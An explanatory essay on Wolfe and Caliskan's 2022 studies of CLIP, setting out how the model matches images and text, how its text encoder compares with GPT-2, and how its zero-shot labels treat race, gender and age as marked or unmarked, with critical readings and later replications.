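# Wolfe and Caliskan on default identities in CLIP: markedness and "American == White"

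## How CLIP places images and words in one space

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining, is an AI model that OpenAI released in January 2021. It turns photographs and text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, in one shared space. The vectors for a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" should point in nearly the same direction. CLIP users can type in any labels, whereas most earlier image classifiers chose from categories fixed during training. CLIP learned to match images and text by training on captions from the web, which reflect their writers' habits in describing other people.

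Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan published three studies of CLIP in 2022, when both were at the University of Washington. Caliskan was among the first to show rigorously that models trained on text pick up human-like biases. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (ACL 2022) examines how training on captioned pictures affects a model's representation of language. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (FAccT 2022) examines whose race, gender or age CLIP labels and whom it labels simply as a person. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (AIES 2022) tests whether CLIP and two similar models equate being American with being White.

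### Two encoders

CLIP consists of two neural networks that work separately until the last step. The text encoder is a smaller version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 63 million parameters, compared with 124 million in the smallest GPT-2, and accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). The text encoder and GPT-2 are both transformers, networks in which each layer updates the vector for every token by mixing in information from other tokens. In these two models, that information comes only from the tokens before it. A marker at the end of the caption follows all the other tokens and can draw on all of them, so CLIP uses the 512 numbers at that marker to represent the caption.

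The image encoder is either a ResNet, an older type of network for images, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and treats them much as the text encoder treats tokens. Wolfe and Caliskan used a Vision Transformer version, ViT-B/32, for the FAccT and AIES papers. They report that this version had over a million downloads from the Transformers software library in the month before 26 April 2022, more than 98% of the library's CLIP downloads. By July 2026 the page that carries OpenAI's *Model Card* for this version listed 23.7 million downloads in a month.

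Finally, CLIP multiplies each summary by a matrix, a step called linear projection, to give both the same number of dimensions. Each result is an embedding, the vector by which the model represents a word, a sentence or an image. CLIP compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is about .71, and doubling either vector doesn't change it.

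The two encoders are not otherwise connected. Most earlier models of this kind mixed image and text features in their inner layers, which makes it hard to tell what either side learned on its own. CLIP's text encoder can be studied separately, and the ACL study depends on this to compare it with GPT-2, which has nearly the same architecture but a very different training objective.

Developers usually build language models that accept pictures by attaching a pretrained image encoder, often CLIP or the later SigLIP (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). Qwen3-VL, for example, starts from the released weights of SigLIP 2 (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This may change, since the recent model Kimi K3 trains its image encoder from scratch, and Brown, Hoang and colleagues found in a controlled comparison that separate pretraining brought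 little advantage (*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, 2026).

### The contrastive loss

At the start of training, both encoders produce useless embeddings. Radford and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For a batch of N pairs, the model computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption, which gives N × N values, only N of which belong to true pairs. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the true pairs relative to the rest, a method called contrastive pretraining.

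The quantity that training reduces is the loss. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, write it as a sum of two parts, one for each direction of matching. With c(i, j) for the cosine between image i and caption j, it comes to:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(c(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(c(i,j)/τ) ) + log( exp(c(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(c(j,i)/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the share of image i's total score that goes to its own caption. The second is the share of caption i's total score that goes to its own image. The model learns the temperature τ along with its other parameters, and a smaller τ makes a given difference in cosine count more.

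A batch of three pairs is enough to show the arithmetic. The cosines below are invented, and so is the temperature, .1.

| | "a dog in the snow" | "a bowl of soup" | "an old violin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | .30 | .10 | .20 |
| Photo of the soup | .15 | .35 | .05 |
| Photo of the violin | .20 | .10 | .25 |

In the first row, dividing the cosines .30, .10 and .20 by .1 and taking exponentials gives 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the right caption gets 20.1 out of 30.2, a share of .67. The other two rows give .84 for the soup and .55 for the violin. The same calculation down the columns, from caption to image, gives .63, .86 and .57. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these six shares, which is .39. If all nine cosines were equal, every share would be one third and the loss would be 1.10.

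Suppose a training step lowers the cosine between the violin photo and the dog caption from .20 to .10 and changes nothing else. The loss drops to .33, although no photo has moved closer to its own caption. Adding .10 to all nine cosines leaves the loss unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same factor. The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so a cosine of .25 between a photograph and a sentence is neither high nor low in itself.

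CLIP's training loss falls when the embeddings capture whatever distinguishes one caption from the others in its batch. If caption writers mention a trait for some people and omit it for others, encoders that reproduce this habit will match more images to their captions correctly, and nothing in the loss formula corrects for it. CLIP could plausibly have learned bias from captions this way, but the formula alone doesn't prove that it did.

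The loss uses only the two summary embeddings, so the vectors for separate patches of a picture are trained only indirectly. Lee and Choi found a curious result of this in a larger CLIP model, where patches covering the object named in a phrase tended to have a *lower* similarity to the phrase than patches elsewhere in the picture. The cosine between a portrait and a label is therefore not a measurement of the face alone, because the embedding summarises the whole photograph, and background, clothing and lighting can all contribute to it.

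### Labelling a picture without further training

Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into categories without being given labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes the candidate labels, the text encoder embeds each label, and the image encoder embeds the picture. The label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's embedding is assigned to the picture. Wolfe and Caliskan note in the ACL paper that CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier zero-shot result.

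The wording of the labels matters. Captions on the web are rarely single words, and Radford and colleagues got better results with a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." Wolfe and Caliskan followed this pattern in the FAccT study, where they tested labels like "a photo of a [race or ethnicity] person" against the plain "a photo of a person".

CLIP gives an image the label with the highest cosine, however small the lead. If a portrait has a cosine of .262 with "a photo of a person" and .261 with "a photo of a female person" (invented figures again), CLIP returns "person". Converting these cosines into probabilities, with the same exponentials as in the loss and a temperature of .01, gives a split of about 52 to 48. A lead of .1 instead of .001 would give odds of roughly 22,000 to 1. In a count of winning labels, though, the portrait adds one to the total for "person" in either case. A very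 small shift in cosine, in the same direction across a whole group of photographs, could therefore change that group's percentage a lot, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the shift was small or large.

The results of zero-shot labelling also depend on the list of labels. CLIP always picks one of them, because it cannot answer that none fits. When OpenAI tested the model on photographs of people, with crime-related and animal categories among the options, it found marked disparities by race and gender, but these shifted with how the testers had defined the categories. OpenAI warns in its model card that CLIP's biases can depend significantly on class design.

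### The training data

Radford and colleagues assembled a dataset, WebImageText, of 400 million pairs of images and English text from the internet. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched with a list of about 500,000 queries. It included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, along with two-word phrases whose words appear together much more often than by chance. They added the names of Wikipedia articles and the entries of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each query could contribute up to 20,000 pairs. This cap keeps popular subjects from dominating the dataset, but it doesn't add pictures of subjects that are rare on the web.

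Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that the frequency threshold could introduce bias by leaving less-mentioned groups underrepresented. OpenAI describes the data as skewed towards developed countries and younger, male internet users.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because OpenAI never released the data, which limits every explanation of where a bias in CLIP comes from. In the FAccT paper, Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that CLIP reflects the language and society that produced its training data, and they point out that the queries came from Wikipedia, an American website. This is a reasonable inference, but the query list determines only which subjects OpenAI searched for, and the captions came from all over the English-language web. The direct test would be to compare how often captions in WebImageText mention race when the person pictured is White and when the person is not, but nobody outside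 OpenAI can run it. A tendency in the model might come from the captions, or equally from who appears in the photographs and how photographers framed them.

Researchers have built substitutes for WebImageText. The best known are LAION-400M, with 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion, both described in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of data filtering with CLIP, notes that LAION uses OpenAI's CLIP to decide which pairs to keep. A bias found in LAION may therefore come partly from CLIP itself. The two collections may also differ in the kind of content that matters here. Earlier researchers found pornographic and misogynistic material in LAION-400M, while OpenAI says it crawled only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. Xu and colleagues instead reconstructed the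 queries OpenAI used, which reproduces its method but does not recover the original 400 million pairs.

### Self-similarity

Zero-shot labelling compares a picture with words. The ACL and FAccT studies also both rely on a measure that compares the members of a group with one another. It is self-similarity, the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors in the group, and Wolfe and Caliskan took the formula from a 2019 study of language models by Kawin Ethayarajh. For n vectors w it reads:

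s = (1 / (n² − n)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Suppose a group has three vectors, A, B and C. The cosine of A and B is .9, and C has a cosine of .6 with each of them. The double sum counts every pair twice, once in each order, which gives 2 × (.9 + .6 + .6) = 4.2. Dividing by 3² − 3 = 6 gives a self-similarity of .70. The formula leaves out the cosine of each vector with itself, which is always 1 and would raise the result to .80.

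In the ACL paper, the vectors represent words and sentences, and a high value means that they point in a narrow range of directions, a condition known as anisotropy. In the FAccT paper, the vectors represent photographs of people of one race, gender or age group, and Wolfe and Caliskan interpret a high value as a sign that the model attends to what the group has in common.

Because self-similarity is an average, it hides differences between pairs. Three vectors with a cosine of .70 for every pair would have the same self-similarity as A, B and C, even though A and B are nearly identical and C differs from both. Self-similarity can also be calculated from m, the length of the average of the n vectors after each is scaled to length 1: s = (nm² − 1)/(n − 1). For a large group, this is very nearly m². High self-similarity therefore means that the vectors in a group point in largely the same direction.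 It does not identify the feature behind that direction, which for a set of portraits might be the sitters' age or race, or the kind of photograph that people tend to take of them.

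## What contrastive pretraining does to word and sentence meaning

OpenAI built CLIP to classify images, and its text encoder served that purpose. In the ACL study, Wolfe and Caliskan examined what this encoder had learned about language. They compared it with the smallest GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next word in web text. Both networks have 12 layers and nearly the same design, although GPT-2 is about twice as large and its vectors have 768 dimensions instead of 512. A large difference between their vectors is therefore more likely to come from training than design.

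### Crowded and spread-out vectors

In both models, a word's vector depends on the words before it, so "bank" gets one vector after "river" and another after "savings". Wolfe and Caliskan ran more than 36,000 sentences from earlier language tests through the two models. They picked 10,000 words at random, each in its sentence, and measured the self-similarity of their vectors (the average cosine between pairs) at each layer.

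In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found anisotropy, meaning that word vectors point in similar directions, in GPT-2 and two other language models. In GPT-2's last layer, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity close to 1.

Anisotropy can obscure meaning when a few large numbers in the vectors dominate their cosine similarity. In the invented vectors A = (10, 1, 0), B = (10, 0, 1) and C = (3, 1, 0), only the last two numbers carry meaning, so A and C mean the same thing, while A and B have no meaning in common. Yet the cosine of A and B is .99 and the cosine of A and C is .98, because the first number is much larger than the other two. The vectors still contain the information about meaning, but cosine similarity ranks the pairs in the wrong order.

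Wolfe and Caliskan found a self-similarity of .96 in GPT-2's top layer and .24 in CLIP's. GPT-2's figure was at least .55 in every layer, while CLIP's fell as low as .06 in layer 4. The five largest numbers in a top-layer vector made up more than 97% of its magnitude in GPT-2, compared with 39% in CLIP. The spread among CLIP's word vectors is a little surprising, because CLIP's loss uses only the vector at the end marker, and the spread is a side effect of training that one vector.

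Wolfe and Caliskan represented each sentence by the vector at its end marker in both models. In CLIP, the self-similarity of these vectors started at .98 and dropped to .25 in the top layer. It started high because the marker is the same token in every sentence and only gradually takes in information from the words before it. In GPT-2, self-similarity stayed at .97 or above in every layer. However, CLIP is trained to match this vector to a picture, while GPT-2 is trained to use it only to help predict what follows the marker, which is usually the start of an unrelated document.

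### Agreement with human ratings

Wolfe and Caliskan also checked the vectors against human judgements, because vectors can be spread out and still be meaningless. Four of their tests use pairs of words that people have rated for similarity or relatedness. In RG65, 51 people rated 65 pairs of nouns from 0 to 4. WordSim-353 covers relatedness more broadly, SimLex-999 mixes nouns, verbs and adjectives, and SimVerb-3500 has 3,500 pairs of verbs. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's cosine similarities put the pairs in the same order as the ratings and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

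ValNorm, the fifth test, measures how much closer each word's vector lies to a set of pleasant words than to a set of unpleasant ones, and correlates the results with people's pleasantness ratings of the same words. Researchers use similar calculations to detect bias by applying them to words or images that represent social groups. Wolfe and Caliskan's ACL paper didn't measure social bias, but its ethics section cites other researchers' findings of bias in CLIP concerning religion, immigration and women.

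For all five tests, the models received each word alone, between a start marker and an end marker. The table gives the score from each model's best layer and from its top layer.

| Test | GPT-2, best layer | CLIP, best layer | GPT-2, top layer | CLIP, top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | .44 | .88 | .23 | .70 |
| WordSim-353 | .44 | .72 | .25 | .51 |
| SimLex-999 | .25 | .48 | .11 | .39 |
| ValNorm | .76 | .88 | .33 | .72 |
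| SimVerb-3500 | .21 | .30 | .07 | .17 |

CLIP's .88 on RG65 was a record for a method that learns from text collections, and its ValNorm score equalled the previous best. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between CLIP and GPT-2 on RG65, even though the test has only 65 word pairs. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about .81 to .93 for CLIP and .22 to .62 for GPT-2.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates both models' results. CLIP's best results came from layers 4 to 9, whereas its comparison with images starts from the top layer. CLIP still beat GPT-2 on every test at the top layer, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing the best layer. The lead is much less impressive for verbs. When Wolfe and Caliskan used CLIP's end-marker vector, which CLIP compares with images, the best SimVerb score was .14, below the .21 that GPT-2's word vectors reached.

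The start marker greatly affects GPT-2's scores. CLIP's software adds it automatically, but GPT-2's doesn't, and people who use GPT-2 often leave it out. Without it, GPT-2's best score was .09 instead of .44 on RG65, and .01 instead of .21 on SimVerb. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, report a pattern that probably explains this. In most of GPT-2's layers, the vectors for tokens in the first position point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine above .99, compared with .623 for tokens elsewhere. A word with nothing before it occupies that first position, and adding the marker moves it to the second.

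Even with the marker, a lone word is an odd input for a model trained on running text. Earlier researchers got better word vectors from GPT-2 by pooling the vectors a word receives in many sentences. CLIP's vectors for lone words also beat these pooled vectors, which drew on up to 100,000 contexts, on every test except SimVerb, where GPT-2 scored .31 and CLIP scored .30.

To test sentence meaning, Wolfe and Caliskan used the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, whose test set has 1,379 sentence pairs with human ratings. CLIP's top layer scored .73, and no layer of GPT-2 exceeded .45. Some of the benchmark's sentences are captions, and the rest come from news and forums. CLIP's lead may come partly from its training, which used only captions, but Wolfe and Caliskan don't report separate scores for each source.

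### What "magnifies" means

The results establish that cosines between CLIP's vectors agree with people's ratings of similarity and pleasantness better than cosines between GPT-2's vectors do. The paper's title says that contrastive pretraining with images "magnifies" the semantics of language representations, which suggests a comparison of one model before and after such training, but the study doesn't include one. OpenAI trained CLIP's text encoder from scratch, as Zhirui Chen (2025) notes in *ROBIN, A TYPE OF CAT*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, so the encoder never contained GPT-2's representations and could not have magnified them.

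GPT-2 is also easy to beat on this measure. *All Bark and No Bite* describes a few "rogue dimensions" that dominate cosine similarity and can hide what a model has learned about language. According to *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021), GPT-2's vectors are far more crowded than those of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that removing the dominant directions can improve GPT-2's results, but they report that CLIP still did better in nearly every case, even against published scores for GPT-2 after such corrections.

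They also conclude that the architecture does not make high anisotropy inevitable. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, lean towards the view that it is inherent. They found anisotropy in language models whose training objectives shouldn't directly cause it, and in transformers that process other kinds of data. In the follow-up, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), they concede that they have identified factors that accompany anisotropy, not its causes. The two positions conflict less than the titles suggest. CLIP shows that a transformer need not crowd its vectors as tightly as GPT-2 does, but its self-similarity also rises towards the top, from .06 to .24, so some tendency towards anisotropy may remain.

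Less crowding among word vectors is not always better. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that some findings in this field rest on unreliable measures, and that some anisotropy, or crowding, may help a model generalise. CLIP's layers fit this more cautious view. Layer 4 has the most spread-out word vectors and scores best on ValNorm and SimVerb, but layers 6, 8 and 9 score best on the other three tests.

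### Contrast or pictures?

CLIP and GPT-2 differ in their training data as well as their objectives. CLIP was trained on captions and GPT-2 on web pages, though the two datasets contain a similar number of words. CLIP's objective also both contrasts right matches with wrong ones and involves images. Wolfe and Caliskan say they cannot separate the effects of these two features, and they suggest comparing CLIP with models that learn by contrasting one piece of text with another.

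In *On the Language Encoder of Contrastive Cross-modal Models*, Zhao, Ono and colleagues (2023) added text-only contrastive training to CLIP. They trained small versions of CLIP on about 2.8 million captioned images. In some, the encoder also processed each caption twice, with random parts of the network switched off, and learned to match the two vectors while separating them from those of other captions. This raised the average score on seven sentence-similarity tests from 55.5 to 57.6 and spread the text vectors more evenly. Training on pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other raised the average to 64.5, though it lowered the score of a CLIP variant called CyCLIP. Contrasting texts with each other can therefore improve on what matching captions to pictures achieves. But all of these models trained on pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pictures contributed.

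Chen's thesis makes the comparison that Wolfe and Caliskan proposed, but with a different test of meaning, based on hypernymy, the relation between a word and its broader category, such as "robin" and "bird". Chen compared the vector for "robin" with the vector for "robin, a type of bird". If the model already represents robins as birds, adding "a type of bird" should change the vector little, whereas adding "a type of feather" should change it more. The main dataset had 14,547 noun pairs, of which 1,337 were true cases of hypernymy.

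Text-only contrastive models generally scored higher than CLIP. The best of them, GTE-base, had an average precision of .43. Average precision is high when the true pairs rank above the false ones, and a random order would score about .09. A larger version of CLIP reached .30. ViT-B/32, the version that Wolfe and Caliskan used for their bias studies, reached .23, level with a simpler text-only model called SimCSE. A model can therefore represent this relation well without images. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because GTE builds on BERT and learned from carefully chosen text, while CLIP's encoder was trained from scratch.

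Images may help models tell hypernymy, as in "robin" and "bird", from pairs in the same category, such as "robin" and "dove". LiT, another model that learned from captioned images, was the best at this. Chen's explanation is that a photograph of a robin always shows a bird but hardly ever a dove. The idea is plausible, but LiT lost its lead on a second dataset with rarer words, such as "lactose" and "disaccharide". Its average precision there was .56, barely above the .50 expected by chance, while GTE-base's was .76.

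### What the text encoder knows

CLIP's large lead over GPT-2 doesn't carry over to language models in general. In *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested four CLIP encoders on a standard set of language tasks. CLIP's scores averaged about 85% of those of BERT and its relative RoBERTa. The gap was widest in judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where ViT-B/32 scored .30 and the base version of BERT .58. On similarity ratings for pairs of captions, the two were almost level, with CLIP at .67 and BERT at .68. CLIP did better, by .44 to .40, at telling whether two captions described the same photograph.

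*Is BERT Blind?*, by Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, shows CLIP's advantage in visual knowledge more clearly. Given only text, CLIP chose the typical colour of an object correctly for 84% of 52 words, compared with 35% for BERT. For typical shapes, the figures were 80% and 56%. When choosing the missing verb in a sentence from ten options, BERT was right 90% of the time and CLIP 13%, hardly better than guessing.

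That last gap is partly an effect of the method. BERT could fill in the blank directly, as it had in training, but CLIP can't, so Alper and colleagues had to infer its answers from cosine similarities. When they did the same with Sentence-BERT, a text-only model, it chose the right verb only 24% of the time. It also got only 20% of the colours right, so the method can't explain CLIP's success with colours. Alper and colleagues also examined how captions describe objects and found that their wording was not the main reason for the improvement, so the pictures themselves seem to matter, at least for colour and shape.

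CLIP may treat sentences with the same meaning differently even if its average scores on similarity tests are good. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, used 190 search queries to rank about a million video stills, then changed the queries' wording or punctuation and ranked the stills again. They tested seven CLIP-type models, though not OpenAI's original. Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap between the old and new top results, and even a full stop at the end of a query could change the ranking. Shuffling a query's keywords had less effect than reducing the query to keywords, which suggests that these models often ignore word order.

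This is compatible with a sentence similarity score of .73. Two paraphrases can have a high cosine similarity and still differ enough to change the ranking of images whose scores are nearly tied.

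## Whom CLIP labels simply as a person

Linguists call a word marked if it carries an extra sign that narrows its meaning, and unmarked if it doesn't. "Lioness" is marked, while "lion" is unmarked and can stand for the whole species. The distinction comes from Nikolai Trubetzkoy's work on pairs of speech sounds. Roman Jakobson extended it to meaning, and later scholars applied it to social categories. People say "a male nurse" more readily than "a female nurse" because they tend to assume that a nurse is a woman. The linguist Deborah Tannen described the unmarked meaning as the one that "goes without saying". In the FAccT study, Wolfe and Caliskan asked which race, gender and age are unmarked in CLIP.

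### The labelling test

Wolfe and Caliskan used the 86,744 training images of FairFace, a collection of face photographs with roughly equal numbers from seven racial or ethnic groups. Online workers had judged each person's race, gender and age range by eye, so the categories may differ from how people identify themselves.

CLIP compared every photograph with "a photo of a person" and with more specific labels for seven races or ethnicities (such as "a photo of a Black person"), two genders, and nine age ranges (such as "a photo of a person between 30 and 39 years old"). A face is unmarked for race if its cosine similarity with "a photo of a person" is higher than with any of the seven race labels, and the same rule applies to gender and age. To compare groups of equal size, Wolfe and Caliskan randomly dropped images from the larger groups and averaged the results of 10,000 such draws.

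CLIP left out race for 47.9% of White faces, compared with under 17% of Middle Eastern faces and 5.0% or less of Black, Latino or Hispanic, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. It left out gender for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. CLIP ranked "person" above all nine age labels for 57.9% of people in their thirties and 56.1% in their forties, but for only 6.7% of people over 70 and less than 1% of children under 10.

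Age and gender interact in CLIP's labels. CLIP left out gender for 59.0% of boys and 38.1% of girls aged 3 to 9, and for 31.1% of boys and 13.3% of girls aged 10 to 19, so it marks girls by gender at a younger age than boys. It also marks age more often for middle-aged women than for middle-aged men, leaving it out for 25.3% of women and 47.4% of men in their fifties.

The gaps are usually even wider between White men and Black women. Among people in their fifties, CLIP left 60.8% of White men and 20.2% of Black women unmarked for age. It left at least 40% of White men unmarked for race in every age range, compared with less than 15% of Black women. Gender labels are the one exception, because from the age of 50, CLIP marked the gender of Black women less often than that of White men.

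### Reading the percentages

White and male are defaults only relative to other groups, since CLIP still gave a race label to 52.1% of White faces and a gender label to 73.3% of male ones.

The rates for race, gender and age are also not comparable, because "person" competed with seven other labels in the race test, two in the gender test and nine in the age test. Random choice would produce "person" 12.5%, 33.3% and 10% of the time, respectively. These baselines are rough, since the labels' scores are not independent. CLIP chose "person" for White faces at almost four times the random rate, but for men at less than the random rate. It usually marks gender for both sexes, and more often for women, which is a weaker finding than that it treats male as the default.

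A face also counts as marked if CLIP gives it the wrong race label. In OpenAI's test on FairFace, CLIP labelled only 58.3% of the people whom annotators had called White as "White", whereas it gave 91.3% of the others their annotated label. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) cite these figures in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*. Some of the 52.1% of White faces that received a race label therefore probably received one other than "White".

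A group can be unmarked without being treated as normal. CLIP left out gender for most small boys, but it seems unlikely that it treats them as the standard human being. A simpler explanation is that young children's faces show their gender less clearly, so neither gender label fits well and "person" comes first. The wording may also contribute, since few people would caption a picture of a five-year-old "a photo of a male person". The exception for older Black women could have a similar cause, because CLIP would leave out their gender more often if it recognised it less reliably, and that would not be a sign of privilege.

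### How similar the faces are

Wolfe and Caliskan looked for the source of these differences in the image embeddings. They calculated each group's self-similarity, which is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of pairs of its photographs.

| Race or ethnicity | Unmarked for race | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9% | .573 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 5.0% or less | .589 |
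| Middle Eastern | under 17% | .594 |
| Black | 5.0% or less | .604 |
| Southeast Asian | under 1.5% | .623 |
| East Asian | under 1.5% | .623 |
| Indian | under 1.5% | .626 |

Men had a self-similarity of .566 and women .592. Self-similarity was highest for children under 3, at .692, and nearly constant between ages 20 and 59, at about .574. It then rose to .623 for people over 70. The gap between men and women widened from .036 for people in their forties to .071 for those over 70.

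Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that photographs of Indian people lie close together because CLIP encodes them as Indian, while it encodes the race of White people less strongly. The table roughly fits this explanation, with White faces at one end and the three Asian groups at the other.

But faces in one group, and the photographs of them, may simply look more alike than those in another. Babies have round faces and little hair, and parents tend to photograph them close up. A competent image model would probably place such pictures near each other even if it were trained without captions. Running the same calculation on a model trained only on images would help to separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't do this.

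Some of the study's own results also fit the attention account badly. Wolfe and Caliskan divided the photographs into 126 groups by race, gender and age, and all ten of the least self-similar groups were male. Six were White, but three were Black men, aged 20 to 29, 30 to 39 and 50 to 59. Black men in their twenties had a self-similarity of .600, the same as White men in their forties. If low self-similarity meant that CLIP paid little attention to race, Black men should often be unmarked for race, yet CLIP ranked "person" first for at most 5.0% of Black faces overall. Black boys under 3 had the highest self-similarity of all, .767, so age clearly matters a lot. The groups do differ in self-similarity, but the difference is weak evidence about what causes it.

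### Captions and the word "White"

The most natural explanation for the race result is that people who write captions mention race mainly when the person shown is not White. They caption a photograph of a White man by the sea "a man on a beach", but sometimes caption a similar photograph of a Black man "a Black man on a beach". A model trained to match captions with pictures would reproduce this habit.

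The make-up of the training photographs could also matter. If most of the people in them are White, the word "person" will mostly accompany White faces, whatever the caption writers' habits. This can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP must have learned from some captions what "Indian" or "Black" people look like. But those captions need not have been about race. Unlike "White", most of the FairFace labels refer to parts of the world, so a holiday picture from Delhi could teach CLIP to connect "Indian" with certain faces.

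The best evidence on who appears in data like CLIP's training set comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). They used AI models to find and label about 200 million people in LAION-400M, the public substitute for that training set. About 28% were labeled White, roughly four times as many as were labeled Black, the next largest group. More than half were given no clear race or ethnicity label. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women.

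Girrbach and colleagues also compared the data with the behaviour of models trained on it. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they calculated how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women rather than men, and measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to photographs of women or of men. The first measure predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in the second, depending on the photographs used. This makes it much more plausible that CLIP's biases come from pairings of captions and pictures, but the result concerns gender. The equivalent analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

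Girrbach and colleagues say that White people are the default in LAION-400M, because general topics like health, ageing and flowers are typical of them. But they drew these topics from AI-written descriptions, which are little evidence of what human caption writers choose to mention. Outsiders can't run the direct test of caption habits on CLIP's own data, but they could run it on LAION-400M's original captions. The test would need some care, because Girrbach and colleagues trained their race classifier on pictures found by searching captions for names of races and countries.

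Another possible cause is the word "White". Captions often use it to describe shirts, walls or snow, so "a photo of a White person" may be a poor label for White people. The hypodescent study gives this some support. Hypodescent is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the less advantaged of their parents' groups, as in the American "one-drop rule". Wolfe and colleagues took portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers had stated their own race or ethnicity, and blended the faces of Black, Asian and Latino volunteers into those of White volunteers in 21 steps. They made 1,000 such series for each pairing and gender.

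At the halfway point, CLIP scored the minority label above "White" for 89.1% of the Asian-White women, 75.8% of the Latina-White women and 69.7% of the Black-White women. Among men, the share exceeded half only for the Black-White blends, at 53.8%. As the faces changed from Black to White, their average cosine similarity with "Black" fell steadily, but their similarity with "White" hardly changed and stayed almost equal to their similarity with "person". Across all the series, scores for "White" correlated with scores for "person" at .60 to .82, compared with .11 to .40 for the other groups' labels.

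Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that White is CLIP's default race, but the correlations have more than one possible explanation. The score for "Black" depends heavily on the race of the face and the score for "person" doesn't, so the correlation between them is low. The scores for "White" and "person" are correlated largely because neither varies much with race. CLIP may have learned that "White" adds almost nothing to "person", as markedness predicts, or it may have failed to learn the racial sense of "white" at all.

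The ambiguity of "white" alone is an unconvincing explanation, because "black" is just as common a colour word and its label works well. A difference in caption habits would explain why one label works better than the other. If captions often say "Black woman" but seldom say "White woman", CLIP would have many chances to learn the racial meaning of "Black" and few to learn that of "White". Repeating the labelling test with "European" or "Caucasian" would show how much the result depends on the word "White".

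### Repeating the test

Wolfe and Caliskan tested one version of CLIP with one style of prompt, and they acknowledge that other prompts or models might give different results. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, repeated the comparison on three sets of faces with the same version of CLIP. They use "markedness" in the opposite sense, so that a group has *high* markedness if CLIP prefers the neutral label. Their statement that White faces have high markedness therefore agrees with Wolfe and Caliskan's finding. The table gives the percentage of faces for which CLIP preferred the neutral label.

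| Group | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.2 | 54.1 | 32.6 |
| Black | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Asian | 0.05 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Men | 2.9 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Women | 6.6 | 0.0 | 11.6 |

The White default appears in all three sets. CausalFace is the most informative because its faces are computer-generated. Each starting face has Asian, Black and White versions of both sexes, with the clothing, background and expression kept as similar as possible, so ordinary differences between photographs of White people and others can't explain the gap. Small differences in brightness remain. This control matters because Hausladen and colleagues found that changing the lighting altered CLIP's scores for traits such as warmth and competence about as much as changing the age did.

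The percentage for White faces varies much more between datasets than the percentages for Black and Asian faces. A near tie between "White" and "person", like the one in the hypodescent study, could explain this, because a small change in the pictures can reverse their order for many faces.

The gender result held up less well. Men were unmarked more often than women only in UTKFace, and in CausalFace the order was reversed. Hausladen and colleagues required "person" to score higher only than the label for the group's own gender, whereas the original test required it to score higher than both gender labels. The zeros for FairFace are therefore puzzling, because their test was easier to pass. They left out people under 20, but that doesn't fully explain the zeros, since Wolfe and Caliskan had found 8.5% of women in their thirties unmarked. The two teams must have differed in their prompts,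 choice of images or image preparation, and the gender gap seems to be sensitive to such details.

Hausladen and colleagues found that, among the CausalFace portraits, Asian women had the highest cosine similarity with neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person", and Black men had the lowest. This counts against Wolfe and Caliskan's suggestion that CLIP represents being White, male and between 20 and 59 as more central to the concept of a person. Their own test didn't measure this, because it compared how well different labels matched each face, not which faces best matched "person".

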